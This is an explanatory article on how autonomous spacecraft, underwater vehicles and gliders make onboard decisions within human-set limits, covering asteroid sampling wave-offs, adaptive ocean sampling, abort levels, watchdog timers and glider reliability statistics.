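The team had an alternative to the lidar only because delays in the lidar's development had led engineers to add a camera-based backup, Natural Feature Tracking. The probe's processor could not run both at once, so the team had to give up the lidar's direct measurement of height. Getzandanner, Berry and colleagues recommend in *Small-Body Proximity Operations & TAG* that future missions combine the two.

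### From a picture to a contact point

Natural Feature Tracking compares pictures with stored terrain, as Perseverance's landing system did at Mars. The team first photographed Bennu on low passes and built a catalogue of three-dimensional models of its surface features. The models used closest to the ground showed details down to the millimetre scale.

During the descent, the software calculated how each feature should look from the probe's estimated position, then searched for that pattern in the latest picture. If the feature appeared slightly to one side of where the software expected it, the position estimate was probably wrong.

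A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain estimates, then determined how far to correct the estimate. In one dimension, the rule is

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₘ²)

The σ values are the uncertainties of the prediction and the measurement. Suppose the prediction is uncertain by 10 metres and the picture by 2 metres, and the picture places the probe 6 metres further along than predicted. K is then 0.96, and the software moves its estimate by about 5.8 metres.

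The probe followed this schedule, which combines the times in NASA's *TAG Sample Collection* (2020) with heights from Berry and colleagues.

| Time before contact | Height | What the probe does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 h 21 min | Under 1 km | Leaves orbit |
| 2 h 56 min | | Starts taking navigation pictures |
| 23 min | | Predicts its position and adjusts the next two burns |
| 22 min | 125 m | "Checkpoint" burn sends it towards the surface |
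| 11 min | 50 m | "Matchpoint" burn slows it and matches Bennu's rotation |
| 9 min | | Predicts where it will touch |
| About 1 min | 5 m | Continues or waves off |

Until the Checkpoint burn, the probe was on a path that would miss Bennu even if its thrusters failed. The simulations showed that by then the probe might be 50 metres ahead of or behind its planned position. The software was expected to estimate the position to within about 2 metres, so it could correct most of that error with the two burns.

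### The hazard map and the wave-off

Even a well-aimed probe might touch down beside a boulder, and engineers calculated that it could tip by up to 25 degrees on contact and hit the boulder as it left. The original software could abort the descent only if the predicted contact point was too far from the centre of the site. Engineers therefore mapped the places where contact would be dangerous and sent the map to the probe, along with new software for using it.

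At a height of 5 metres, the new software calculated the probability of an unsafe contact:

P(unsafe) = ∬ p(x, y) dx dy, taken over the hazardous areas of the map

Here p(x, y) describes how likely the probe is to touch each point, given the prediction and its uncertainty. If the result exceeded a threshold the team had set, the probe would make its back-away burn immediately.

The team expected the predicted contact point to be accurate to within 1.27 metres, three times the standard deviation. If the predicted point is 1.27 metres outside a hazard with a straight edge, the chance of hitting the hazard is 0.13%, and at 42 centimetres it is 16%. The software could therefore call off a descent even when the predicted point was on safe ground, if a hazard was too close.

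In the planning that Berry and colleagues describe, the team chose the threshold so that the total risk of unsafe contact at a site was 0.5%, half of what the project allowed. At that threshold, some hazards were too small to trigger a wave-off, and the probe would have continued towards them. The maps marked these hazards in pink.

People also had to choose between two sites, Nightingale and Osprey. Nightingale had more fine material, but the estimated risk of a wave-off there was just under 8%, about ten times the risk at Osprey. Most of the mission's planning board preferred Nightingale because a sample from there was more likely to be large enough. A minority doubted the predictions about the surface material and preferred Osprey, where the probe was more likely to reach the ground. Project leaders chose Nightingale with NASA's agreement. Allowing for both a wave-off and an unsafe contact,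 the chance of a safe touch on the first attempt was at least 91.5%.

The option to wave off made a site as small as Nightingale acceptable. But waving off might have disturbed the surface with thruster exhaust and forced the team to move to Osprey for the next attempt.

This was one reason the team debated in 2020 whether to hold a second rehearsal. The first, on April 14, had gone well. Some members wanted to attempt the sampling next and rely on the wave-off if there was a problem. Others wanted more data before risking the site. The project held the second rehearsal on August 11 and postponed the sampling until October.

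OSIRIS-REx had fewer options during its descent than Perseverance, which selected its own landing spot from the safe places within reach. People had already chosen the asteroid site, decided what counted as a hazard and set the acceptable risk. The software could correct the spacecraft's path to that site or abort the touch, but it could not choose another site.

### What happened at contact

At 5 metres, the software put the probability of unsafe contact at 0%, so the probe continued and touched down within a metre of its target. Norman, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking*, report that the contact point was 3.5 centimetres from the software's last prediction and the contact time differed by 1.4 seconds. This is strong evidence that the prediction the wave-off depended on was accurate. The wave-off was never needed, although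 the probe had made a smaller back-away burn at the end of the first rehearsal.

The asteroid's surface was much less predictable. NASA's *OSIRIS-REx Tags Asteroid Bennu Videos* gives the contact time as about six seconds. The day after, the team estimated that the sampling head had sunk 2 centimetres into Bennu, but later analysis put the depth at up to nearly half a metre. At its original speed, the head would have travelled 60 centimetres in six seconds, so the surface seems to have slowed it very little. The nitrogen gas that the probe released to stir up material threw out a huge shower of debris.

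Two days later, pictures showed that the sampling head was leaking. A rock had wedged its flap open, which had never happened in tests on Earth. Controllers had time to intervene in this case. They cancelled a plan to measure the sample's mass by spinning the probe, because the motion would have shaken out more material. They also stowed the sample early. The capsule brought 121.6 grams to Earth in 2023, twice the required amount.

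The hazard map could not have shown such soft ground, because it recorded only boulders and slopes that might damage the probe. The planned departure still worked because engineers had made the back-away burn large enough for a wide range of contact conditions.

### Hayabusa2's markers and hold points

Japan's Hayabusa2 touched the asteroid Ryugu twice in 2019. Its engineers had expected flat areas up to 50 metres in radius, but the largest were only about 3 metres. *Hayabusa2*, an account by Yasuda, Matsushima and Kamiya from the company NEC, describes how this changed the plan. The craft was originally going to drop a reflective target marker during its descent and follow it down. Instead, it dropped the marker on an earlier visit, and the team measured the marker's position relative to a safe spot.

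To find the marker, Hayabusa2 took one picture with a flash and one without, and subtracted one from the other. The marker reflected the flash strongly, so it remained as a bright spot. The craft calculated its position from its height and the direction of the marker. This required much less knowledge of the terrain than the method used at Bennu, but the craft first had to place the marker accurately.

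During a rehearsal in September 2018, the lidar lost the surface at a height of about 600 metres, and the automatic abort stopped the descent and made the craft climb away. *Regarding Touchdown 1 Rehearsal 1 (TD1-R1)*, from the Japanese space agency JAXA, suggests that Ryugu's dark surface reflected too little light. JAXA changed the lidar's settings and repeated the rehearsal. In a third rehearsal that October, the craft dropped its marker from about 13 metres and tracked it. A lidar error cut short another descent in May 2019.

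Hayabusa2 first touched down on February 22, 2019, about a metre from its target, but the dust it raised clouded the camera and laser sensors. JAXA then had to decide whether to risk the craft, and the sample it already carried, for material from below the surface. In June it approved a second touchdown after finding that the risk would be no greater than the first time.

The plan in JAXA's *Asteroid explorer, Hayabusa2, reporter briefing* (2019) and the results published two weeks later show how people and software divided the decisions.

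| Height | Who decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km | Operators | Start the descent? |
| 5 km | Operators | Continue? |
| Lower in the descent | Operators | Final go or no-go |
| 30 m | Software | Is the marker in view? |
| 12.5 m | Software | Are position and speed within limits? |
| 8.5 m | Software | Are position and speed still within limits? |

Below 5 kilometres, the delay prevented operators from steering accurately, but for a while they could still call off the descent. The craft hovered at 30 and 8.5 metres, which could delay touchdown by up to 40 minutes from the earliest planned time.

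The software followed two tables that people had written. One listed the conditions to check and where to branch, and the other listed the commands for each branch. Between touchdowns, the team changed both tables to allow for the clouded sensors. The craft now had to find its marker from 30 metres instead of 45, and the team added a time limit. JAXA said that these changes kept the craft at least as safe as before but slightly lowered the chance of getting a sample.

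Hayabusa2's software also guarded against false touchdown signals. The spacecraft detected touchdown when its sampling tube compressed slightly, but the burn that started the final descent could also shake the tube, so the software ignored the sensor for the first 50 seconds after the burn. Mars Polar Lander's software had no such protection against early signals. Hayabusa2 touched down on July 11, 2019, and JAXA measured the landing point at 60 centimetres from the target.

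### Tianwen-2's first sample

China's Tianwen-2 probe collected its first sample from the asteroid 2016 HO3 on December 5, 2026, according to the China National Space Administration. Xinhua, the state news agency, calls the asteroid the smallest body any mission has sampled (*China's Tianwen-2 probe conducts first asteroid sampling*, 2026). At a height of 30 metres, the probe matched the asteroid's rotation and lined up with the site. It then descended vertically, made contact at 11:59 a.m. Beijing time, collected material with brushes and a jet of gas, and climbed away. Video from the probe confirmed it had a sample.

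The probe had arrived in July. The team then spent months studying the asteroid's complicated rotation and testing the probe's control and sampling strategy in descents to different heights. The probe may collect more samples before leaving in April 2027 if its safety can be ensured. Xinhua gives no distance from the target and does not describe the conditions for an automatic wave-off, so it is too early to compare the probe's safeguards with those of the other two missions.

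### More decisions on board at Apophis

OSIRIS-REx is on its way to another asteroid, Apophis, under the name OSIRIS-APEX. A 2025 plan by Moreau and colleagues proposes using the software that guided the four-hour descent at Bennu for routine navigation as well. At Bennu, people calculated the probe's path in a 24-hour process that often required two shifts a day, six days a week. At Apophis, the software would update its position estimate every two or three hours and use the estimate to point the instruments. In a simulation of one mapping phase, the instruments covered 82% of the surface with these onboard updates, compared with 42% with two updates a week from Earth.

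Moreau and colleagues also acknowledge that it will be difficult to analyse the probe's safety before each activity if the software can change where the probe points. They plan to keep sending a path calculated on Earth, about once a week, as a backup and a reference for detecting faults.

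## Underwater vehicles that plan and sample for themselves

Algal blooms, plumes and fronts (boundaries between two kinds of water) move, so oceanographers cannot map them months before sampling, as engineers did with the stationary boulders on Bennu. Zhang, Kieft and colleagues (2019) measured a drift of 0.27 metres per second, or almost a kilometre an hour, in an eddy north of Hawaii (*Autonomous Tracking and Sampling of the Deep Chlorophyll Maximum Layer*). At that speed, a vehicle sent back to the position of a six-hour-old sighting would miss by nearly 6 kilometres.

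In 2010, the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) in California tracked patches of microscopic algae with an autonomous underwater vehicle that reported by satellite. Jim Bellingham, who conceived the vehicle, explains in MBARI's *New long-range undersea robot goes the distance* that by the time the vehicle had reported a promising patch and received the order to go back, the patch had moved. Steering the vehicle day and night also exhausted the operators.

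Finding the right depth is even harder, because a layer of algae near the coast can be less than a metre thick (Zhang, Ryan and colleagues, 2019, *Targeted Sampling by Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*). On a ship, someone lowers instruments and uses the readings to decide at what depth to close the sampling bottles. The bottles are about a metre tall, so they can be taller than the layer.

### T-REX and its nested control loops

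*Adaptive Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (McGann, Py and colleagues, 2008) describes MBARI's first approach, an onboard planning system called T-REX (Teleo-Reactive Executive). It used EUROPA2, which came from the same line of NASA planning software as Remote Agent. Remote Agent sometimes needed 90 minutes to make a plan. Conditions in the sea can change within that time, so the plan would start from a situation that no longer exists.

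T-REX divided the work among three control loops, called reactors. Each looked only as far ahead as its decisions required.

| Reactor | Example of how far it looks ahead | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Mission Manager | 10 hours, the whole mission | Chooses and orders the goals, such as surveying an area |
| Navigator | 60 seconds | Turns the next steps into commands and triggers water samples |
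| Vehicle control | Does not plan | Carries out commands such as "descend" or "get a GPS fix" |

Reactors passed goals down to one another and observations back up. Once a second, T-REX compared the observations with its plans. It did this even while planning, because the planner worked in small steps and took in new observations between them. If the observations contradicted a reactor's plan, the reactor discarded the plan and made a new one from the vehicle's actual state. An unexpected event in the next minute usually affected only the Navigator, so the ten-hour plan could stay unchanged.

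T-REX also had to estimate whether the vehicle was inside the feature that scientists wanted to sample. For one kind of feature, a sheet of particles drifting up from the seabed, it had only two optical readings to go on. It used a hidden Markov model, a standard way to estimate something that cannot be measured directly from a series of imperfect readings:

p(in) = a × p(reading | in) × [p(in | was in) × p₀(in) + p(in | was out) × p₀(out)]

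Here p₀ is the previous step's estimate, and a is a factor that makes the probabilities of "in" and "out" add up to 1. Suppose the previous estimate was 30%, and the vehicle has a 90% chance of staying inside the sheet if it was inside and a 10% chance of entering if it was outside. Suppose also that the probability of a cloudy reading is 80% inside the sheet and 10% outside. One cloudy reading then raises the estimate to 80%, and a second raises it to 96%.

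When "in" was clearly the more likely state and the vehicle was far enough from its earlier samples, T-REX selected a canister and filled it. It used a similar estimate to set the spacing between the legs of the survey.

In the main field trial, T-REX ran a four-hour survey over Monterey Canyon and issued 188 commands, about one every 77 seconds. It tracked 28 timelines, like those in Remote Agent's planner. The planner was idle 90% of the time and used less than 1% of the processor on average. McGann and colleagues report that T-REX took no samples outside the target on this survey or on another through a plume of estuary water.

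The trial showed that a planner could run on a small computer at sea and keep up with events. The 188 commands are weaker evidence of scientific benefit, because an operator could have written a script with just as many. Measuring the benefit would require a scripted mission through the same water at the same time to compare against.

### Sampling a peak and following a front

MBARI's vehicles also sample adaptively with much simpler rules. Software can recognise a peak in a signal only after the vehicle has passed it, which is too late to take a sample in a thin layer. One rule, in use since 2009, solves this problem.

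The vehicle moves up and down as it travels, so it crosses the layer repeatedly. On the first crossing, the software stores the highest reading of chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae. On the second, usually within a few hundred metres, it triggers a sampler as soon as the reading reaches the stored value. The sampler takes in 1.5 litres in one or two seconds. If the second peak is lower than the first, the software doesn't trigger a sampler, which keeps the vehicle's 20 samplers for the water richest in algae. The software also checks that the water scatters more light there, because algae can glow more strongly without being more numerous.

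In spring 2015, Monterey Bay had the most toxic algal bloom ever recorded there. The depth of its densest part varied between 0 and 30 metres. Two samplers moored at 4 and 6 metres missed this part whenever it was deeper, while the AUV consistently sampled within it.

To find a front, the software can compare temperatures at different depths. Along the coast, wind can draw cold water up from below until the temperature is almost the same from top to bottom. Sheltered water nearby remains warm at the surface and cold underneath. Zhang and colleagues measure the difference with an index:

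V = (1/M) Σ |Tᵢ − T̄|

V is the average absolute difference between Tᵢ, the temperature at each of M depths, and T̄, the mean of those temperatures. If the temperatures at three depths are 15, 13 and 11 °C, V is 1.33 °C, and if they are 11.2, 11.0 and 10.8 °C, V is 0.13 °C. When V crosses a threshold on several successive climbs and dives, the vehicle has crossed the front. Waiting for several profiles delays detection but prevents the vehicle from reacting to an isolated patch of water.

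In June 2012, an AUV used this rule to cross a front in Monterey Bay 23 times in four days. After each crossing, it continued for 4 kilometres and turned back. Over the four days, the upwelling weakened and the sheltered water advanced about 10 kilometres west. A survey along fixed lines could have been left entirely on one side of the front.

### Staying in the chlorophyll layer

That vehicle belonged to MBARI's long-range class of AUVs, which are 3.2 metres long and travel by propeller at 0.5 to 1 metre per second. They can also adjust their buoyancy and drift to save power. One has covered 1,800 kilometres in three weeks on a single set of batteries. According to its *Long-range AUV (LRAUV)*, MBARI projects a range of over 2,000 kilometres and expects the vehicles to contact shore by satellite perhaps a few times a day.

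In March and April 2018, MBARI used autonomous underwater vehicles to study the deep chlorophyll maximum, a layer of algae about 100 metres down in the open ocean. The layer lies between well-lit water with few nutrients and deeper, darker water with more. Vehicles have difficulty staying in the layer because waves inside the ocean raise and lower it by tens of metres.

On March 28, an AUV called Aku spiralled down to 260 metres, well below the layer, and recorded chlorophyll and temperature on the way. The chlorophyll sensor was noisy, so the software averaged the last eight seconds of readings, which made the signal lag by four seconds. The software averaged the temperature in the same way, so that both signals lagged equally and it could match the chlorophyll peak to the right temperature. The peak was at 102 metres, where the water was 21.04 °C. Aku then turned and climbed until it reached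 water of that temperature again.

For the next three days, the vehicle followed temperature rather than chlorophyll. The layer tends to rise and fall with water of a particular density, which here depended mainly on temperature. Temperature was also steadier than the chlorophyll reading, which varied over the day. The software continuously adjusted the vehicle's depth, and 98% of its readings were within 0.15 °C of the target. The water at that temperature moved between depths of 83 and 124 metres. The layer was only 8 metres thick on the first dive, so a vehicle holding a fixed depth would often have been outside it.

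Aku sampled on a timer, once every three hours, because the scientists wanted to see how the microbes changed between day and night. It collected 24 samples this way, and each took 65 minutes to filter. On the fourth day, it followed a preset sequence and collected 14 more from inside, above and below the layer. It stayed submerged for all four days.

Aku measured the target temperature only once, on its first dive. If the algae had later become densest in water of another temperature, Aku would have kept following the old one. Peoples, Eppley and colleagues (2026), in *Diel and eddy driven changes in microbial gene expression and biogeochemistry*, report that the temperature of the layer rose from about 20.4 to 21.0 °C between the two parts of the expedition, partly because the vehicles were then further from the centre of the eddy. This rise is four times the margin within which Aku normally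 kept to its target. Repeating the search dive occasionally would correct the error, but Aku would have to leave the layer each time.

### Three vehicles in one eddy

Two other vehicles followed Aku by sound. Opah, a second long-range AUV, spiralled around it between depths of 50 and 200 metres, measuring the water above and below. Mola, a Wave Glider on the surface, got its own position from GPS, which allowed the team to locate Aku to within about 50 metres.

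Opah's measurements confirmed that Aku had stayed in the chlorophyll layer. The two vehicles were 840 metres apart on average and never more than 3 kilometres. Over 3 kilometres, the depth of the layer typically differed by 7 metres, about half its average thickness, so the comparison is reasonable. But the vehicles exchanged no data during the mission, so Aku could not have reacted if Opah had found that the algae had moved.

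Aku also stayed with roughly the same body of water. It circled at a radius of about 10 metres while the current carried it 72 kilometres in 74 hours. A drifting float released nearby travelled 71 kilometres in the same time.

The scientific results took eight years to appear. Peoples and colleagues analysed gene activity in 97 samples from the layer, 61 of them collected by Aku and the rest from a ship. Nearly 20% of the activity followed a daily cycle, although less than 1% of the light at the surface reaches that depth. As the eddy weakened, activity shifted from microbes that use light towards those that get energy from ammonia. Aku's samples were especially useful for studying the daily cycle because the vehicle took them at regular intervals from water it was following.

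### Limits on what the vehicle may choose

Bellingham said that nobody can predict exactly how such a vehicle will behave, and that this is the purpose of the design. Operators therefore need limits that hold whatever the software does.

On the long-range AUV, these limits are part of the mission script. *Scripting language for state configured layered control* (Godin, Bellingham and colleagues, 2010) describes the language, which is designed to let people who are not programmers write missions and be fairly certain what the vehicle will do. A script calls on behaviours, small programs for single tasks such as following a temperature or staying above a certain depth. When behaviours conflict, the one with the higher priority prevails. For example, if the chlorophyll layer sinks to 130 metres and a depth limit of 120 metres has the higher priority, the vehicle stops at 120 metres and loses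 the layer. Operators can protect the vehicle by ranking all such limits above the scientific tasks.

MBARI's *Deprecated/Engineering/depthLimit.xml*, a retired script for an engineering test, shows what the limits can look like.

| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Longest duration of the mission | 6 hours |
| Interval for contacting shore | 60 minutes |
| Greatest depth | 310 metres |
| Smallest height above the seabed | 10 metres |
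| Smallest distance from the coast | 3 kilometres |

Operators choose the values for each mission, and Aku's four days under water must have required much longer time limits. The script also contains a reminder to set the vehicle's separate "stop" and "abort" depths appropriately. The limits therefore depend partly on operators keeping several settings consistent. If someone plans a deeper mission but forgets to change the abort depth, the vehicle may end its work early.

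Limits can also work in stages. MIT software for marine vehicles lets operators draw two boundaries around the permitted area. A vehicle that crosses the inner one steers back. If it cannot turn in time and crosses the outer one, the software stops it. The software can also enforce limits on time, depth and height above the seabed.

Stopping is a safe response for most AUVs because they are slightly buoyant and float to the surface. The long-range AUV can make itself neutrally buoyant, which saves energy but removes this protection. If all its systems failed in that state, it would drift underwater and be very difficult to find. MBARI's engineers therefore gave some of its fail-safe systems their own power supplies. During the Hawaii trial, Mola could also end Aku's mission by sound, but only while the two vehicles were within range of each other.

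The vehicle cannot determine from its priorities or boundaries whether it is following the right thing. Aku could have spent four days in the wrong layer without breaking any limits, and the scientists would have had the full evidence only after recovering the vehicle with its measurements and samples.

### Longer missions and naval vehicles

According to MBARI's project page, *Long-range AUV (LRAUV)*, the institute now has eight long-range AUVs, which have spent more than 36,000 hours at sea. That is an average of about 188 days each. MBARI has also begun to license the design to companies. Zhang's *Finding and Tracking a Phytoplankton Patch by a Long-Range Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* describes how one of the vehicles found and followed patches of algae in 2021. The vehicles can also follow other features, including temperature and salinity fronts (MBARI, 2026). In each case, scientists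 choose the signal beforehand and the vehicle works out how to follow it.

The next constraint is energy. MBARI is developing an offshore station where the vehicles could recharge, which would extend deployments from weeks to six months or more. Longer deployments would let a vehicle waste more time on a wrong target unless it reported often enough for people to notice the mistake.

Navies want long endurance for other reasons. In September 2025 the Australian government announced an A$1.7 billion contract for a fleet of Ghost Sharks, extra-large AUVs built by Anduril, which had already delivered three prototypes. The Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025) describes the Ghost Sharks as carrying out intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and strike "stealthily and at long range".

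The announcement does not specify what a Ghost Shark may do while out of contact, including whether it may change its own route or select a target, whether a person must approve each strike, and what it does if an expected order does not arrive. These questions matter far more for an armed vehicle than for one that collects water samples. They are also harder to settle, because approval from shore requires a communication link, and surfacing or transmitting to get one makes the vehicle easier to detect.

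## What gliders and floats do when contact is lost

An underwater glider loses contact with its operators on every dive, so its software has to treat a few hours of silence as normal and a longer silence as a fault. Scientists have mostly used three commercial models: the Slocum, the Seaglider and the Spray. The *Slocum Glider Operations Manual* (2010), from the glider's maker, Teledyne Webb Research, describes how the Slocum handles both kinds of silence.

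### A normal dive

A glider has no propeller. To dive, the 200-metre version of the Slocum draws seawater into a cylinder in its nose, which makes it heavier than the surrounding water and tips it downwards. Its wings turn part of the sinking into forward motion. At a set depth, or a set height above the seabed, a piston pushes the water out and the glider climbs. A typical deep dive goes down to 1,000 metres and back in six hours and covers 6 kilometres (Rudnick, Davis and Sherman, 2016, *Spray Underwater Glider Operations*).

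GPS does not work under water, so the glider estimates its position from its heading, pitch and depth. At the surface, it inflates an air bladder to lift the antennas in its tail clear of the water, then gets a GPS fix. It attributes any difference between the fix and its estimate to the current, and allows for that current on the next dive. If the glider surfaces 1.5 kilometres north of its estimated position after six hours, the current averaged about 0.07 metres per second northwards.

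The glider then calls a computer on shore through the Iridium satellites. It sends only some of its measurements, to keep the call short, and collects any new instructions for the next dive, such as different waypoints or depths. If no instructions arrive within a set time, it continues its existing mission, so operators don't have to approve each dive.

### When the call fails

A missed call may be due to a problem, usually temporary, with the satellite service or the computer on shore. A Slocum glider waiting at the surface without a mission keeps trying to call. Once connected, a pilot can tell it to hang up and call back later, normally within 30 minutes, to save power.

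The glider also has a separate transmitter that sends the glider's last known GPS position to the Argos satellites. The Argos service can locate the transmitter to within about 100 metres even without that position. SWFSC's *Glider Lab*, a guide for glider operators, points pilots to Argos if a glider misses a call. Pilots cannot send commands to the glider through Argos.

If the Slocum's computer restarts, it starts a default mission, initial.mi, unless somebody intervenes within 120 seconds. A Rutgers University log (2026) records that a glider aborted initial.mi on March 10, 2026, because the mission had exceeded its time limit. Judging by the mission clock, the glider began another mission, lastgasp.mi, about three minutes later. Two hours after the abort, it was at the surface again, having reached a waypoint.

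The Seaglider's recovery phase is closer to a spacecraft's safe mode. According to its *Parameter Reference Manual*, the glider stays at the surface, sleeping between calls, until a pilot sends a command to resume diving. This gives people time to diagnose a fault, but the glider drifts while they do.

A glider can also lose contact because of the instructions it receives. In February 2012, Seaglider SG522 was working in the Weddell Sea off Antarctica when the wind changed and sea ice began drifting. After dive 156, its pilot sent new settings to help it avoid the ice. One setting made it surface only after every second dive and end the other dives at a depth of 5 metres. Another made it call after every second dive.

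| Dive | Where it ends | Does the glider call? |
|---|---|---|
| 157 | At the surface | No |
| 158 | 5 metres down | Yes |
| 159 | At the surface | No |
| 160 | 5 metres down | Yes |

Each setting was reasonable by itself, but together they made the glider try to call only when it was under water. *Analysis of causation of loss of communication with marine autonomous systems* (Brito, Smeed and Griffiths, 2014) reports that an inquiry considered this explanation beyond doubt. The team searched for the glider using Argos positions without success and gave up a month after its last call.

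Brito and colleagues suggest that a Seaglider should surface and call after a set time without contact, regardless of its other settings. Slocum gliders already had such a rule. The rule would probably have restored contact with SG522, but it might also have brought the glider up under the ice its pilot wanted to avoid.

Low batteries can also make recovery impossible. Pilots of one German glider misjudged how fast its batteries would run down, and the recovery was a day late. By then, each satellite call drew enough power to trigger a low-voltage abort, a problem the pilots could have fixed only through a stable call.

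### Three levels of abort

A Slocum's mission file sets limits on depth, mission time, battery voltage and other variables. The glider also carries two leak sensors, which normally read 2.5 volts. Moisture short-circuits them, and a reading below 2 volts triggers an abort.

The glider can abort in three ways, each of which relies on less of the software.

| Abort | What still runs | How it ends |
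|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Everything except the mission's own instructions | The glider detects the surface, or a pilot intervenes |
| Out-of-band | Only the programs that operate the pump, radio and other devices | A pilot intervenes |
| Hardware | An independent timer circuit | The glider drops its weight |

In the first two, the glider pumps out water to rise and switches on its radios. It drops its weight only for a further reason. A log from Rutgers University (2023) records an abort on a glider with a working depth of 360 metres and a crush depth of 400. The software checked the glider's depth, whether it was failing to rise or had taken too long to ascend, and whether the depth sensor had failed. None of these checks found a problem, so the glider kept its weight.

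Another glider aborted its mission late on June 30, 2022, because of a leak in its forward compartment. In this case, the log from Rutgers University (2022) shows that the software started the weight's release.

### The weight and its timer

The weight is a 470-gram piece of lead in the tail. A wire holds it against a spring. To release the weight, the glider passes a current through the wire, which makes the wire corrode until it breaks. This takes about 15 minutes in salt water and four hours in fresh water.

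The independent watchdog timer triggers the release of the weight if it runs out. A GPS fix or a command typed by a pilot resets it, because either one shows that the glider is at the surface. The manual gives the time limit as 18 hours in one place and as either 2 or 16 hours in another. The 2-hour setting would drop the weight in the middle of a six-hour dive, so it suits only short dives.

The software normally acts before the watchdog. A sample mission in Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum G2 Glider Operators Training Guide* (2012) aborts if nothing has reset the watchdog for 13.5 hours. If the watchdog is on one of its longer settings, the software then has at least two and a half hours to bring the glider up without losing the weight.

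A spacecraft's command-loss timer restarts only when a command arrives, but a GPS fix can reset a glider's watchdog even when the glider has heard from no one. The watchdog therefore will not run out if the satellite phone breaks but GPS still works. This keeps the watchdog from dropping the emergency weight of a glider that can still dive and surface, but pilots need another rule, or the Argos signal, to deal with the broken phone.

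Dropping the lead weight can lift the glider only if the glider has not taken on too much water. The drop adds about 430 grams of lift, allowing for the water the lead displaces. The 200-metre model's piston moves about 500 cubic centimetres of water in total, so a glider that is neutrally buoyant with the piston halfway is about 260 grams too heavy with the piston stuck in the diving position. Dropping the weight would then leave it about 170 grams lighter than neutral, and a leak of 170 millilitres, less than a cup, would cancel that.

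A brake holds the pump still between movements so that water pressure cannot push it back. The pump therefore does not return to a safe position by itself, and a glider that loses power on the way down presumably stays too heavy to rise. For this reason, the glider carries a separate emergency battery for the watchdog, the weight release and the Argos transmitter.

A single fault can disable a glider's separate communication and positioning systems. A Slocum glider called Willy was deployed north of Mallorca on February 25, 2008, and soon lost contact. It turned up on a beach in Corsica on June 11. One leak had destroyed its Iridium, GPS and Argos equipment, so the glider could not report its position even though it had stayed afloat, or at least returned to the surface.

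### Why a release should work by default

The Slocum drops its weight only if a working battery sends current through the wire. A designer could reverse this by using an electromagnet that holds the weight only while current flows. The watchdog timer would then cut the current if the computer stopped resetting the timer.

| What goes wrong | Current releases the weight | Current holds the weight |
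|---|---|---|
| All batteries fail | Weight stays on | Weight drops |
| The cable to the release breaks | Weight stays on | Weight drops |
| The computer freezes | Weight drops if the watchdog works | Weight drops if the watchdog works |
| Power fails briefly on a healthy glider | Weight stays on | Weight drops unnecessarily |

The first two rows show why a weight release that works by default is more reliable. The loss of power that disables the vehicle also frees the weight, so engineers don't have to foresee how the power might fail. The release can still fail if its mechanism jams.

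It can also act sooner. A glider sinking at 0.1 metres per second would cover the 40 metres between the working and crush depths in the 2023 log in less than seven minutes. Corroding the wire takes about twice as long, so the Slocum's release could come too late in deep water even if corrosion started immediately. The release is more useful for a glider resting on a shallow seabed or hanging at a depth it can survive.

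An electromagnet that holds a weight uses energy throughout the mission. A full set of the Slocum's alkaline batteries holds 7,800 kilojoules, according to the manual. A magnet that drew a tenth of a watt would use about 780 kilojoules in 90 days, a tenth of the total.

A glider may also drop its weight when it did not need to, which is a false release. It then floats at the surface, cannot dive again and drifts until somebody collects it. If losing a glider costs ten times as much as ending a mission early and sending a boat, a default release is worthwhile as long as it causes fewer than ten false releases for each glider it saves. Far from land, a recovery may cost more than the glider is worth.

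The attempt to send a glider around the world shows how long a vehicle can wait at the surface. Redwing, a larger version of the Slocum glider, entered the water on October 11, 2025, about 43 miles southeast of Woods Hole, Massachusetts (Marine Technology News, *Redwing Glider Successfully Launched in Global Ocean Mission*, 2025). It is planned to travel 73,000 kilometres in five years, according to *Robot submarine embarks on world first mission around the globe* from RUCOOL, Rutgers University's ocean observing centre.

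On January 16, 2026, after 97 days, Redwing surfaced unexpectedly, sent an abort alert and could not dive again. RUCOOL's *Redwing recovery* reports that the data showed a sudden movement at depth. The team attributes this to a large marine animal damaging the buoyancy system. Redwing drifted for four months while students and ocean modellers forecast its path. On May 18, an organisation that coordinates ocean instruments learned of the problem and found a sailing research ship passing nearby. The ship's crew picked up Redwing the next day.

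Ocean News & Technology's *Redwing Takes a Pause in Global Autonomous Journey for Repairs* presents the recovery as a break in the mission. The first leg covered only part of the Atlantic, so it provides little evidence of whether a glider can last five years. The surfacing and position reports worked, making it possible to recover the vehicle and its data. But finding a ship took 123 days, longer than Redwing had spent on its mission.

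### How often gliders finish their missions

Two studies reached very different conclusions about glider reliability. *Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design* (Brito, Smeed and Griffiths, 2014) used records from 12 European laboratories that had bought their gliders. Rudnick and colleagues (2016) analysed missions by the Spray, a glider they had developed themselves.

| | European laboratories | Spray developers |
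|---|---|---|
| Missions | 205, from 2008 to 2012 | 297 longer than five days, since 2004 |
| Total time at sea | About 5,750 days | 28,091 days |
| Missions with serious problems | 63 ended early | 49 had critical problems |
| Gliders lost | 10 | 9 |
| Losses per year at sea | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Estimated survival | 50% reach 90 days without ending early (deep gliders) | 83% reach 100 days without a critical problem |

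Simply counting completed missions would not give these survival rates, because many missions were meant to be short. The European study used the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies the survival rates of successive periods:

S = Π (nᵢ − dᵢ) / nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of gliders still on their missions at the start of period i, and dᵢ is the number that fail during it. Suppose 100 gliders set out and 5 fail in the first week. Another 10 return as planned, and 5 of the remaining 85 fail in the second week. The two-week survival rate is 95/100 × 80/85, or about 89%. The 10 gliders that returned are left out of n₂ but don't count as failures.

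Brito and colleagues estimate that a shallow glider has a 59% chance of completing a 30-day mission. (Their conclusions swap this figure with the one for deep gliders, but their calculations support the version given here.) The failure rate stayed roughly constant after the first days at sea, so watching a glider closely for its first week or two would not have revealed most of the later failures.

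Leaks ended 15 missions early, battery or power problems ended nine, and buoyancy pump failures ended six. Fourteen of the leaks were on Slocum gliders, perhaps because their owners opened them more often and disturbed the seals. Six of the nine battery or power problems were on Seagliders, which made up only a fifth of the missions.

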